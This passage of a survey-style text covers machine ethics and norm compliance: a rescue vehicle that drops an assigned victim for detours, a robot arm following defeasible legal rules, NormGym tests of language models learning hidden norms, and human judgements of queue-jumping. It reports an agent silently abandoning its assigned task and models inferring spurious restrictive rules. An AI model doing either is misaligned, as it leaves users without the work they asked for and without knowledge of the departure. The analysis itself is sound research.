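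The UD agent overlooks John's death because its prediction stops when Sheila is on board. All the victims have the same deadline, so if she is still alive then, John is too, and the 100-point penalty for a death never counts against a detour. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would count this penalty. The low completion rates of the Utilitarian and UD agents therefore show the danger of looking only as far as the next pick-up and are not a fair test of utilitarianism.

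In the no-penalty condition, the UD agent's completion rate for the assigned rescue was 0.507. The Dutiful agent's was 0.811, the same as that of the Deontic agent, which never stops for anyone else. The Dutiful agent also rescued more victims on average, 1.540 against 1.361 for the UD agent, even though it turns down people it could have saved. A vehicle that reaches John in time can often pick up a second victim afterwards, so it may save more people than one that takes Sheila and loses John.

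The added condition may not be the only reason the Dutiful agent does better, because that agent is also limited to one extra victim per mission and the UD agent isn't. The vehicle holds two people, so this limit always keeps a place free for John. A UD agent that picks up two people on the way has no room for him. The researchers could have separated the two effects by testing an agent with the limit but without the condition.

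As written, the condition also fails when John is already beyond saving. "CanStillSucceed" is then false for every other victim, so the vehicle would drive past people it could rescue. The researchers say the agent should protect its commitment only while it can still fulfill it. To express this, the formula would have to require that if the vehicle can still rescue John now, it can also do so after the detour.

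In most of the planners described earlier, the assigned task didn't need a rule to protect it, because a plan had to reach the goal to count as a plan. Here the agent can rewrite its task list on the way, so the assigned rescue becomes one of several obligations, with a deadline, and needs its own rule. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) recall an old example from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque of a robot that agrees to fetch a beer, doesn't bring it, and explains that it decided to do something else. They argue that a machine may depart from its orders but must give reasons, and that people must be able to overrule it in at least some cases. In one example, a nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient is showing signs of cardiac arrest. The UD agent can't give a reason of that kind, because Sheila's need is no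 more urgent than John's.

Firefighters have a similar rule. California's FIRESCOPE *Firefighter Incident Safety and Accountability Guidelines* (2019) prohibit "freelancing", which means acting at an incident without an assignment or without telling the commander. A crew that meets an immediate threat may have to act alone, but it must then keep the action short, try to report it, and ask for new orders. The UD agent tells nobody that it has left John, so the user can't send another vehicle.

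### The people left in the hazard zones

The Dutiful agent puts the hazard norm first, the assigned rescue second and everyone else third. If John is inside a hazard zone, it apparently leaves him there, just as the Deontic agent does. Both agents comply fully with the norm, and John appears in the results only as an assigned rescue that they did not complete.

Other victims in hazard zones have even less chance of rescue, because no agent may make a detour to them. Even the Utilitarian agent, which is supposed to accept a violation when the benefit is large enough, will drive through smoke to reach someone outside it but won't stop for a person in the smoke unless that person is its assigned victim. The experiment therefore can't measure how many more people an agent could save by entering the zones for them, and the comparison of total rescues probably understates how many rescues the prohibition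 prevents.

The simulation also leaves out the harm that the norm is meant to prevent, since entering a hazard zone never damages the vehicle or hurts a passenger. In the no-penalty condition, entering a zone only adds one to the violation count, so the norm leads to about 19 fewer rescues per 100 assigned without preventing any harm that the simulation records. In a real fire, a vehicle that entered a hazard zone might break down and strand its passenger.

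Real rescue rules forbid entry in some cases and allow exceptions in others. For dangers such as fallen power lines or an imminent building collapse, FIRESCOPE requires three strands of barrier tape and forbids anyone to enter until the danger has passed and the commander agrees. It also requires a crew to have at least four people before two of them enter a burning building, but fewer may act if they find someone in immediate danger whom they could save. The department must then investigate and send the fire chief a written report. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival* likewise tell crews to take "vigilant and measured risk" for lives that they can save and none for lives that they can't. Since these rules let people risk their own lives, it is hard to see why an empty vehicle should never take the same risk.

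The experiment has only one kind of hazard and one norm, so it can't test such distinctions or a conflict between two prohibitions. When a move would break several directives at once, the agent in *R-HTN* picks one arbitrarily and responds to that. The rules for changing the task list are also written by hand for this domain and mention victims and hazard zones by name. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer would have to write new rules for any other task.

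They also didn't ask anyone whether the agents were right to leave people in the hazard zones. Slavkovik and colleagues would let the user decide some of these cases. In an emergency, a user who has the authority and accepts liability could overrule a refusal that protects only the machine. The user in the simulation can assign John's rescue but can't tell the vehicle to go in and get him.

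## A robot arm under written rules: from a verdict to a motion constraint

A robot arm moves through continuous space and has to work out from camera images where things are, whereas the rescue vehicle moved from cell to cell on a map and its program always had the correct position of every hazard. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) applied written rules to such an arm in simulation. The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of 3 × 3 cells, each 13.3 cm wide, to the cell opposite its starting cell. The centre cell is off limits unless a coloured sign is green. The sign turns green when the arm pushes the cube into a yellow cell, but if the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red instead and the arm has to stop.

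Waldner and colleagues call these rules laws, but they could just as well express a moral norm if the centre were a bedroom and the green sign the resident's consent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* treats traffic laws, queuing customs and ethical norms of fairness as norms about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the supervisor of the vegan Pacman used the same logic as the arm. Once someone has written the rule down, the remaining work is the same for legal and moral norms. A program has to decide from sensor data whether the rule's conditions hold, derive a verdict, and turn the verdict into a test that a motion planner can run. Legal and moral norms differ before that stage, because a law has an official text to check the encoding against, whereas people rarely write their moral norms down and may disagree about the wording.

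### Rules that other rules can override

The arm's rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, which combines the deontic operators with defeasible rules. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule overrides it. In the formulas, ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission.

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | cube ⇒O ¬centre | The cube must not be in the centre cell |
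| Licence | green ⇒P centre | If the sign is green, the cube may be in the centre |
| Red-sign rule | red ⇒O centre | If the sign is red, the cube must be in the centre |
| Stop rule | P centre, P ¬centre ⇒O ¬moving | If being in the centre and staying out are both permitted, the arm must not move |
| Repair rule | cube ⇒O ¬centre ⊗ exit | The cube must not be in the centre; if it is, it must leave |

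The designer also states which rules are stronger. The licence is stronger than the ban, so the cube may enter the centre when the sign is green. Translating the curtains rule meant writing every exception into its conditions, but here the designer can add an exception as a separate rule without changing the ban.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, explain why such an exception should be a permission rather than a duty. If a designer encodes the sign "U-turn permitted" as an obligation that overrides the usual prohibition, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. They also show that the time needed to compute all conclusions grows only linearly with the size of the rule set.

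When the sign is red, the ban conflicts with the red-sign rule and neither is stronger, so the logic derives neither duty. Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never makes the same thing both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the ranking of rules has no cycles and the initial facts don't already conflict. In one of their examples, vehicles must not enter a park, but in an emergency they must. If nobody has stated which rule is stronger, an ambulance is neither forbidden nor obliged to enter, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. The conflict between two strict duties leaves the driver free to do either, which is probably not what the author of either rule wanted.

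Waldner and colleagues use this situation as a warning signal. When both options are permitted, the stop rule requires the arm to stay still. The red-sign rule makes little sense by itself, because it requires the cube to go into the cell it should have avoided. It seems to be there only to conflict with the ban.

The stop rule also depends on what counts as permitted. Under Governatori and colleagues' definition of weak permission, both options are permitted under a green sign too, since no duty then requires the cube to enter or to stay out. The arm would therefore freeze when it was allowed to move. It didn't freeze in the experiment, so the program must use a narrower definition, presumably one that counts an option as permitted only if some rule supports it. The simpler rule "red ⇒O ¬moving" would have stopped the arm without this complication.

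The symbol ⊗ in the repair rule is the compensatory operator, which Governatori and Rotolo, in *Logic of Violations*, introduced to express contrary-to-duty obligations. In "a ⊗ b", a is obligatory, and b becomes obligatory only if the duty to do a is in force and the facts show that it has not been met. A chain can have more than two parts. Governatori and colleagues use the example of an invoice:

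pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest

A customer who ignores the first two duties but pays with 10% interest has still complied with the contract. If the designer had written the duties as three separate rules, the program would record two breaches.

The operator solves a problem that earlier made repair duties useless alongside hard constraints. The planner never proposes pushing the cube into the forbidden centre, so it can't evade the ban by planning to enter and then leave. If the cube ends up there anyway, the facts change, and the goal of the next plan becomes the nearest legal cell.

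The separate ban remains broken even after the cube leaves the centre, and the sign will still turn red at the checkpoint because the cube has been there. If the arm pushes the cube in by mistake and straight out again, it satisfies the repair rule but still has to stop before reaching its goal.

A second experiment tested the repair duty when the rules changed. Midway through each run, Waldner and colleagues reset the sign and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these it had entered while a green sign permitted it, a permission the reset withdrew. In 114 of the 152 runs, the arm had pushed the cube into a legal cell by the next time step.

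### Pruning the search tree

The arm's planner uses a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which grows a tree of possible movements by trying actions from the states it has already reached. It relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action. The planner goes through these steps before each push:

1. The world model converts the camera image and the arm's joint readings into a long list of numbers, called a latent.
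2. Small networks called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the latent. These readings become the facts for the logic program, which derives what is currently forbidden.
3. The planner adds a candidate push to the tree, and the world model predicts the latent that would follow.
4. A probe reads the cube's predicted position. If the position is forbidden, the planner prunes the branch, so no further pushes can grow from it.
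5. The planner returns the first branch that reaches the goal. If none does, it returns the legal branch that ends closest to the goal.
6. The arm performs only the first push of that branch and then starts again with a new image.

Here the verdict constrains the choice of action, whereas the ethical governor vetoed an action after the controller had chosen it. The logic takes 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push takes 12.5 seconds.

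Waldner and colleagues compared this agent, which they call "social", with two others. The "realistic" agent ignores the rules and takes the branch that ends closest to the goal. The "deviant" agent keeps every branch but adds a price for each violation:

cost of a branch = final distance to the goal + λ × number of violations

They set λ to 0.067 m, half the width of a cell. A branch through the centre therefore wins if it brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal for each violation. Suppose the tree contains only two branches:

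| Branch | Distance left | Violations | Cost without rules | Cost with a price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the centre | 0.050 m | 1 | 0.050 | 0.117 |
| Around the centre | 0.133 m | 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The agent without rules and the agent that penalises rule violations both push the cube through the centre. The pruning agent goes around because it has removed the branch that goes through the centre. The penalising agent would also go around if its penalty were above 0.083 m.

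Minimum-violation planning is a middle way. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) applies it to search trees of this kind. The planner considers only trajectories that reach the goal, picks those with the least serious violations, weighted by how long each lasts, and uses travel time only to break ties. The paper's example is a car that should stay in the right lane but may leave it if something blocks the lane. Given the two branches above, the planner would go around if both eventually reached the goal, and cross the centre only if there were no other way. As in Principles2Plan, though, reaching the goal then takes priority over every rule.

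### Compliance and success over 400 runs

Each agent attempted eight tasks 50 times, for a total of 400 runs. A run counted as a success if the middle of the cube reached the goal cell, and as law-abiding if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell. The pruning agent abided by the law in 64.7% of runs and succeeded in 66.2%. Its abidance rate was 5.9 times that of the agent without rules. The last column of the table covers only the rule about the centre, so the pruning agent's figure is slightly higher there:

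| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the forbidden centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pays a price per violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Prunes violations | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Most of the drop in the pruning agent's success rate probably comes from the stop rule, whereas in the rescue experiment it came from the prohibition. Once the cube has strayed into the centre, the sign turns red at the checkpoint and the pruning agent gives up the task. It obeyed the stop rule at all 1,311 decisions where the rule applied. The pricing agent obeyed it at 215 of 568 and the agent without rules at none of 523, so a breach rarely kept either of them from the goal.

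The sign changed the pruning agent's behaviour. When the centre was forbidden, the agent moved the cube into it at 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green. The agent without rules, whose choices the sign does not affect, moved the cube there less often under a green sign (35.6%) than under the ban (72.7%). The pruning agent's increase is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of where the cube happened to be when the sign turned green.

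### A hard constraint that the cube breaks anyway

The ban is a hard constraint in the pruning agent's search tree, but part of the cube still entered an illegal cell in more than a third of the runs. Such a constraint can fail in practice because the planner tests the cube's predicted position, which can differ from where the cube ends up.

Waldner and colleagues call this the "grounding isomorphism gap". The prediction was off by 3.1 cm on average, by at least 6.7 cm in one push in ten, and by at least 19 cm, more than a cell's width, in one in a hundred. These errors are large for this grid because a 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has only 2.15 cm to spare on each side. If the planner aims for the exact middle of a cell next to the centre, an average error in the wrong direction puts the cube's edge over the line.

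When they gave the same planner the cube's true position from the simulator, abidance rose from 64.7% to 93%. Errors in perception and prediction therefore account for about 28 percentage points of the failures, which were avoided without changing the logic. The remaining 7% reflects limits of the planner and the simulated environment.

Perception errors also produced duties that should never have arisen. The pruning agent received 129 duties to move the cube out of the centre. In 68 of these cases the cube wasn't there, so the agent had to change its goal to repair a breach that had not happened. Compliance scores don't record these unnecessary detours because they break no rule. With a moral norm, a similar error could make a care robot apologise for entering a bedroom it had only passed.

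Waldner and colleagues could find these false alarms because the system logs every decision with the rule that applied and the facts behind it. Comparing the log with the simulator's data shows whether a failure came from reasoning or perception. On a real robot, this comparison would need another source for the true position.

When the planner added a 4 cm safety margin to the cube's size, abidance rose to 88.7%, recovering about 24 of the 28 points lost to perception, and success rose too. The grid leaves little room for a larger margin. If the margin applies on every side and the whole cube has to stay on the grid, a 9 cm cube with a 4 cm margin needs 13 cm of a 13.3 cm cell to pass beside the centre. A 6.7 cm margin would cover about 90% of the errors but leave no legal path around the centre.

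Any filter that works from imperfect perception has to trade missed violations against unnecessary refusals. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study filters that score each proposed action for danger and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. A method called conformal calibration sets the threshold from n actions already known to be unsafe. If δ is the acceptable probability of letting an unsafe action through, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their scores:

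k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

With 99 known unsafe actions and δ = 0.05, k is 5. At most four of the 99 score below the threshold, and a new unsafe action has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it. This guarantee holds only if new unsafe actions statistically resemble the known ones, and it does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. Waldner and colleagues suggest related methods for the large errors that their margin cannot cover.

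Mootz and colleagues also measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse in order to block unsafe ones. They group situations and actions that look alike to the robot. If a group contains both safe and unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per group can't block the unsafe ones without also refusing the safe ones. If 20 of every 100 safe actions are in such mixed groups, this kind of filter must refuse at least 20% of safe actions to block every unsafe one. In their navigation test, the design with a separate network trained only to recognise danger mixed safe and unsafe actions least, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. Better perception of whatever the norm concerns can therefore reduce violations without making the robot refuse more safe actions.

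A fixed margin is also too small when the world model is unusually wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each prediction with what the robot then observes, and make the safety filter more cautious as the difference grows. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An existing method that detects disagreement among several predictors failed to react because they all made the same mistake, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

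Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real Franka arm, the model that Waldner and colleagues simulated. The arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival method. However, it can respond only after an error has appeared, and Cao and Bansal claim no formal guarantee of safety.

### Four readings of "not in the centre cell"

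Even with perfect perception, someone would have to decide what "the cube is in the centre cell" means. It could refer to the cube's middle point or to any part of the cube, and it could apply throughout each movement or only when the cube is at rest between pushes. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) defines the meaning of a norm in a physical setting as the set of trajectories that comply with it. By that definition, the ban has at least four meanings, because each combination of these choices allows a different set of trajectories.

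Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs per agent under all four readings. The table shows the percentage of runs that complied with the rule about the centre:

| What must stay out, and when | Ignores the rules | Pays a price | Prunes violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any part of the cube, throughout | 11.3 | 44.8 | 65.5 |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0 | 49.7 | 83.3 |
| The middle of the cube, throughout | 13.8 | 55.7 | 94.8 |
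| The middle of the cube, at rest | 35.2 | 68.0 | 97.8 |

For the pruning agent, the choice of reading changes the share of runs judged to break the rule by 32.3 percentage points, from one in three to almost none. That is more than the difference between camera-based and perfect perception. Waldner and colleagues call this the "ontological isomorphism gap" and admit that their own choice of measures was an ad hoc engineering judgement. They rescored the old runs, so the table shows how the verdict on the same behaviour changes, not what the arm would do if the planner enforced each reading. Under a looser reading, the planner could allow routes that cut across the corner of the centre.

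The planner perceives the cube only between pushes, so it can miss violations that occur during a push. In 17.8% of the pruning agent's runs, the cube was clear of the forbidden centre cell whenever it was at rest, but part of it crossed that cell during a push. These are about half of all the runs that failed under the strictest reading. A norm about the whole path therefore needs a test that also covers the cube's movement during each push.

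The right reading depends on the reason for the rule. If the centre cell is covered in wet paint, a single touch by the cube's edge would damage it. If the rule only keeps the cell free for another object, only the cube's resting position may matter. If the rule keeps a robot out of a bedroom to protect privacy, none of the four readings is adequate, because a robot parked outside the door with its camera pointing in complies with all of them.

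One partial remedy is to make the measurement part of the rule. In the "rulebooks" used by Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, each rule has its own measure of how badly a trajectory violates it. For a rule against collisions, the measure might be the energy of the impact. When the outcome is uncertain, the designer also chooses how to summarise the risk, for example by the average or the worst case, and sets a threshold below which the risk doesn't count:

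violation = the larger of (risk − threshold) and 0

For the cube, the measure could be the area over the line multiplied by the time it stays there, so clipping a corner counts for less than stopping in the middle. With a yes-or-no flag like the pricing agent's, both would count the same.

Waldner and colleagues similarly propose that lawmakers issue each rule with the physical test they had in mind when drafting it, so that others can check the engineer's choice. This could work for regulations about robots in warehouses or on roads. A norm such as "respect people's privacy" has no drafter to supply the test, so the engineer has to choose one, ideally after asking the people it is meant to protect.

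## What people accept: the NormGym tests and judgements about breaking rules

Asking people about their norms helps only if they can state them, and many norms come to mind only when somebody breaks one. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a new employee's first day at a care home. The employee has to learn unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. Li and colleagues built a simulated community to test whether a language model can learn such a norm by watching others and making mistakes.

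### A newcomer in a café

The simulation is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a hospital. The model controls a newcomer, who shares the grid with between five and nine programmed agents and has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm applies throughout. Any agent can physically break it, but a red X then appears on the offender for one step, in view of everyone. The 50 norms fall into four families:

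| Family | Norms | Example | A move is permitted if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 12 | Nobody may enter zone Q | the new square is not in Q |
| Procedure | 11 | Visit zone Q before sitting down | the new square is not a chair, or the agent has been in Q |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step right, then straight away from the counter | it fits a queue of that shape |
| Allocation | 11 | At most two agents may be in zone R | the new square is not in R, or at most one other agent is there |

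The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't know them from its training data. None of them requires an agent to do anything by a deadline, so an agent can comply by never approaching its goals. To count such an agent as a failure, Li and colleagues measure "joint success", which requires the newcomer to reach both goals without ever breaking the norm.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from. At every step, the model writes down the norm it has inferred so far, and the last version stays fixed for the test. The test has three episodes in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout the model has not seen. In all six, the shortest route breaks the norm. For example, if the norm is "do not leave through the bottom door", the newcomer's seat is next to that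 door.

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage for the café first, then for the unseen layouts. Task success is the share of goals reached, whether or not the newcomer kept the norm.

| Agent | Task success | Joint success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner without the norm | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Planner given the norm | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7 / 97.0 | 90.7 / 88.7 |
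| Claude Opus 5, not told | 95.7 / 96.7 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, not told | 86.3 / 83.0 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not told | 90.3 / 87.7 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
| People, best result for each norm | 100 / 100 | 88 / 88 |

The planner's joint success is zero because of how the test is designed, since the planner always takes the shortest route. An agent without norms would not necessarily offend on every errand in a real café.

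The human score of 88% reflects only the best of about four attempts at each norm, since 50 people each tried two norms from a set of 25. Li and colleagues report the best attempts because they wanted to show only that the tasks are solvable. The models' scores are averages over all 50 norms, so the gap between 55% and 88% probably overstates how much better people are. A fair comparison would also take the model's best of four attempts.

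### Knowing a norm and obeying it

GPT-5.6 Sol took the test both with and without being told the norm, which helps separate failures to know the norm from failures to follow it. In the café, telling it the norm raised its joint success from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing what the community expected. In the remaining 9.3% of episodes, it broke the norm or didn't finish the task even though it had been told the correct norm.

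The planner given the norm succeeded every time. It treats the norm as a hard constraint by assigning an infinite cost to every move that would break it. However, it had two advantages that the robot arm in the previous section lacked. It received everyone's exact position, and it used the same definition of a violation as the program that checked its behaviour. Its perfect score also shows that a compliant plan always existed, so the test includes no norm conflicts.

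Penalties worked badly for agents that learned by trial and error. Li and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner separately on each norm for a million steps, giving it 10 points for each goal and deducting 20 for each violation. In the café, one version reached only 10.7% of its goals. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, it reached all of them. The penalties presumably taught it to avoid violations and collisions by not pursuing its goals.

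The language models' beliefs improved most after they received a red X themselves, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for more than 50 steps that it had to keep its distance from agents of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this belief, all without a sanction, but revised the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. The human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both others' behaviour and their own mistakes. A care robot that learned as the models do would have to upset residents to learn which actions to avoid.

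The models also inferred rules that were not part of the norm. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol split each model's final belief into separate rules and compare them with the true norm. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious, meaning that the norm neither stated nor implied them. In one case, Claude Opus 5's belief described queueing correctly but also included a rule to keep clear of the doorways. If a designer gave such a belief to a planner as hard constraints, the planner would exclude plans that nobody objects to. A care robot, for example, might not come through the door when a resident called. NormGym's joint score does not penalize spurious rules as long as the newcomer still reaches its goals.

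None of these figures measures acceptability. In NormGym, the red X appears exactly when a move breaks the norm, so the community disapproves of every violation and of nothing else. Real communities make exceptions for people who have a good reason to break a norm, even in queues.

### When people think it is all right to jump a queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the norm that people in a queue get served in the order in which they arrived. They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one place only: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In each scenario, someone wants to skip the queue for a particular reason, and the participant answers yes or no to whether this is acceptable. Some examples:

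| Place | Wants what the queue is for | Wants something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deli | is diabetic and urgently needs sugar; wants another soda | dropped a spoon; wants more tap water |
| Bathroom | is about to vomit; is a friend of someone at the front | only needs to wash their hands; has come to clean |
| Airport | has a flight in 20 minutes; has a flight in 3 hours | left a jacket at the check-in counter; works at a café inside |

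The share of people who said yes varied by degrees from scenario to scenario. If people had applied a flat ban on skipping the queue, nearly everyone would have answered no every time. If they had applied the rule "you may skip the queue only if you don't want what it is for", the scenarios would have split into two clear groups.

Awad and colleagues take this as a first hint that people don't follow a simple rule. But each participant gave only yes-or-no answers, so the gradation exists only across the group. If 60% approve of a scenario, each person may have weighed the case and found it close, or six in ten may just as well follow one strict rule and the rest another. The difference matters to a robot's designer because a more flexible planner might satisfy people who all find a case close, but no planner can satisfy people whose rules contradict each other.

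Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the people in the queue would be, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation skipped it, a test that philosophers and psychologists call universalization. The universalization estimates tracked the moral judgements more closely than any other estimate. How much the queue-jumper would gain had no detectable effect on these judgements.

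Judgements about skipping the queue at the airport differed significantly from those about the other two places. Awad and colleagues conclude that the place alone may sometimes determine people's judgement. This is hard to tell from their design, because the reasons for skipping the queue also varied by place.

They then propose a model called a SEP-net, which has three layers:

1. **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as where the queue is and why someone wants to skip it. The agent can't change them.
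2. **Evaluation variables** are the agent's estimates for that situation, such as the effect on the last person in the queue or the result of universalization.
3. **Preference variables** hold the judgement. A table lists which answer the agent prefers, "acceptable" or "not acceptable", for each combination of values in the layers above.

For the dropped spoon, the agent might estimate that the queue loses ten seconds and that nobody would suffer if everyone who dropped a spoon did the same. For these estimates, the table gives "acceptable". The agent can also judge a scenario without making any estimates, as when someone rejects all queue-jumping at airports. Awad and colleagues identify this shortcut with fast, rule-based thinking and the longer path with slow deliberation.

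Awad and colleagues built the network from statistical tests of which variables affect which, but they don't report testing whether it predicts judgements about new reasons. The network gives a single answer for each combination of values, so it can't represent the gradation in judgements that prompted them to build it. A robot at the back of a queue does need a single answer, but somebody still has to decide how large a majority makes an action "acceptable". They plan to convert their data into preferences for automated planners, which would make the queue norm a soft constraint.

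### Exceptions nobody foresaw

Awad and colleagues argue that explicit rules go wrong when they are too general to fit an unusual case. This looks like an argument against hard constraints, since a planner with the constraint "never skip the queue" would make a customer who needs a spoon wait in line for it.

The obvious reply is to write the exceptions into the norm's context, as in an "unless" clause:

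always: the robot does not skip the queue, unless e₁ or e₂ or … or eₖ

Here each e is a situation in which most people approve. With enough exceptions, this constraint matches the majority's verdict in all 25 scenarios, and the same method works for any finite list of verdicts. The study is therefore evidence against short constraints, but it doesn't rule out hard constraints that match people's judgement.

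The robot can act wrongly in a case that is not on the list. Suppose it is clearing tables in the deli when a customer starts choking. It should go straight to the cashier, who can call an ambulance. But the designer thought of spoons, tap water and diabetics, not choking, so the planner excludes every plan that skips the queue, and the robot waits in line.

A penalty for skipping the queue does better only under a certain condition:

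| What the designer provided | Hard constraint | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An exception for choking | goes to the cashier | goes to the cashier |
| No exception, but a high cost for any injury, and a model that predicts choking as an injury | waits | goes to the cashier |
| Neither | waits | waits |

In the last row, the planner has no reason to accept the penalty, because skipping the queue gains nothing in its model. Penalties help in the middle row, where the designer foresaw the harm but not how it would happen. That case is probably common, since it is easier to give injury a large weight than to list every accident that could happen in a deli.

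The same freedom lets a planner with penalties break the norm when people would object. Awad and colleagues point out that buying a soda may hold up the queue no longer than asking for tap water, yet they expect people to accept skipping the queue only for the water. A planner that weighs the customer's thirst against the delay would treat the two requests alike.

A designer who wants to keep the hard constraint can add a general exception, such as "unless waiting would let someone come to serious harm". Universalization offers a broader one. Let U(s) be the estimated effect on everyone if all people in situation s skipped the queue:

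always: the robot does not skip the queue, unless U(s) ≥ 0

This is still a hard constraint in form. It covers the choking customer and any other case that nobody foresaw, provided that the robot estimates U correctly. But the robot now makes the moral judgement when it estimates U, whereas a plain prohibition requires no estimate. If the robot overestimates U, the constraint can permit an action that it should forbid.

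The reply works fully for exceptions that people can list beforehand. To handle the rest, the robot would need the kind of judgement that the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. How much this matters depends on the norm. "Do not skip the queue" has many exceptions, and a mistake in either direction usually delays someone by a few seconds. For a norm such as "do not give medicine without permission", a wrong exception could kill someone, so a plain prohibition with a short list of exceptions may be safer, even though it will eventually be wrong in some unforeseen case.

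### Collecting norms and exceptions from people

A designer can also make the list longer before the robot meets the public. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose a way to do this. They extend the earlier notation N = D_C A with three parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community that has the norm, and P is how far its members follow it. The force f measures how strongly they demand it of one another, from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest duty.

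The method begins by asking the community questions. In one study, similar to the earlier experiment with pictures of everyday scenes, 80 people had up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do in that scene. In a second study, 100 people saw a picture and a series of actions, and judged whether each action was prescribed or prohibited in that place.

People listed about 1.5 more prescriptions than prohibitions per place, agreed on the prescriptions more, and recognised them faster. Of the 80 most common prescriptions, 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. Hard constraints express prohibitions most naturally, so a designer who asks people for norms will get the least complete answers about the norms the planner most needs. Watching people doesn't fill this gap. Malle and colleagues note that members of a law-abiding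 community rarely break prohibitions, so a robot seldom sees a violation it could learn from. NormGym avoids this problem by including an agent that ignores the norm.

The collected norms form a starting set, which people then correct in a "Norm Learning Game". For example, a teacher tells the simulated robot that it is at the front desk and that a nurse has asked it to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a plan. The teacher can then say that the robot misunderstood the situation, missed a norm (such as asking the chief physician before collecting pain medication), or gave a norm too much or too little weight. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot's mistakes don't hurt anyone.

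The robot learns exceptions as variants of a context. After learning "in a patient's room, be quiet", it may later learn "in a patient's room, if the patient asks a question, answer it". Each correction adds an unforeseen exception to the robot's list. But the game can reveal only the exceptions that come up in it, so the robot would learn to make an exception for a choking customer only if a customer choked in a simulated deli.

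Malle and colleagues don't treat all norms as hard constraints. Their planner would look for the plan with the lowest total penalty for violations, and even efficiency would count as a norm, perhaps with a force of 0.3. They also suggest a fixed threshold of force at which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm off against another. This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen cases as long as a supervisor responds. They had not yet tested the full method on a robot.

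The method also assumes that a community largely agrees. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 people, using requests like "hand me the spatula", made to a robot while someone is cooking. The scene might contain a dirty spatula that everyone shares and a clean one that belongs to the speaker. Participants chose the object or objects they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept only the 51 of 120 scenes in which the object that fitted their norm got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, between 31% and 65% of answers named that object alone, depending on the norm.

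Many of the other answers included both the expected object and alternatives, so people had considered the norm but didn't think it left only one acceptable choice. Agreement was lowest when two norms conflicted, for example over whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first. A robot that treats one answer as obligatory in such a scene will surprise many people.

### How people rate robots that keep or break rules

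The most direct evidence on whether people want their own rules kept comes from a factory study by Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*. Users drew traffic rules for a transport robot on a map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The robot's first route obeyed every rule. The program then showed each user up to 20 pairs of routes, and the user chose the one they preferred from each pair. Some of the routes broke rules to save time.

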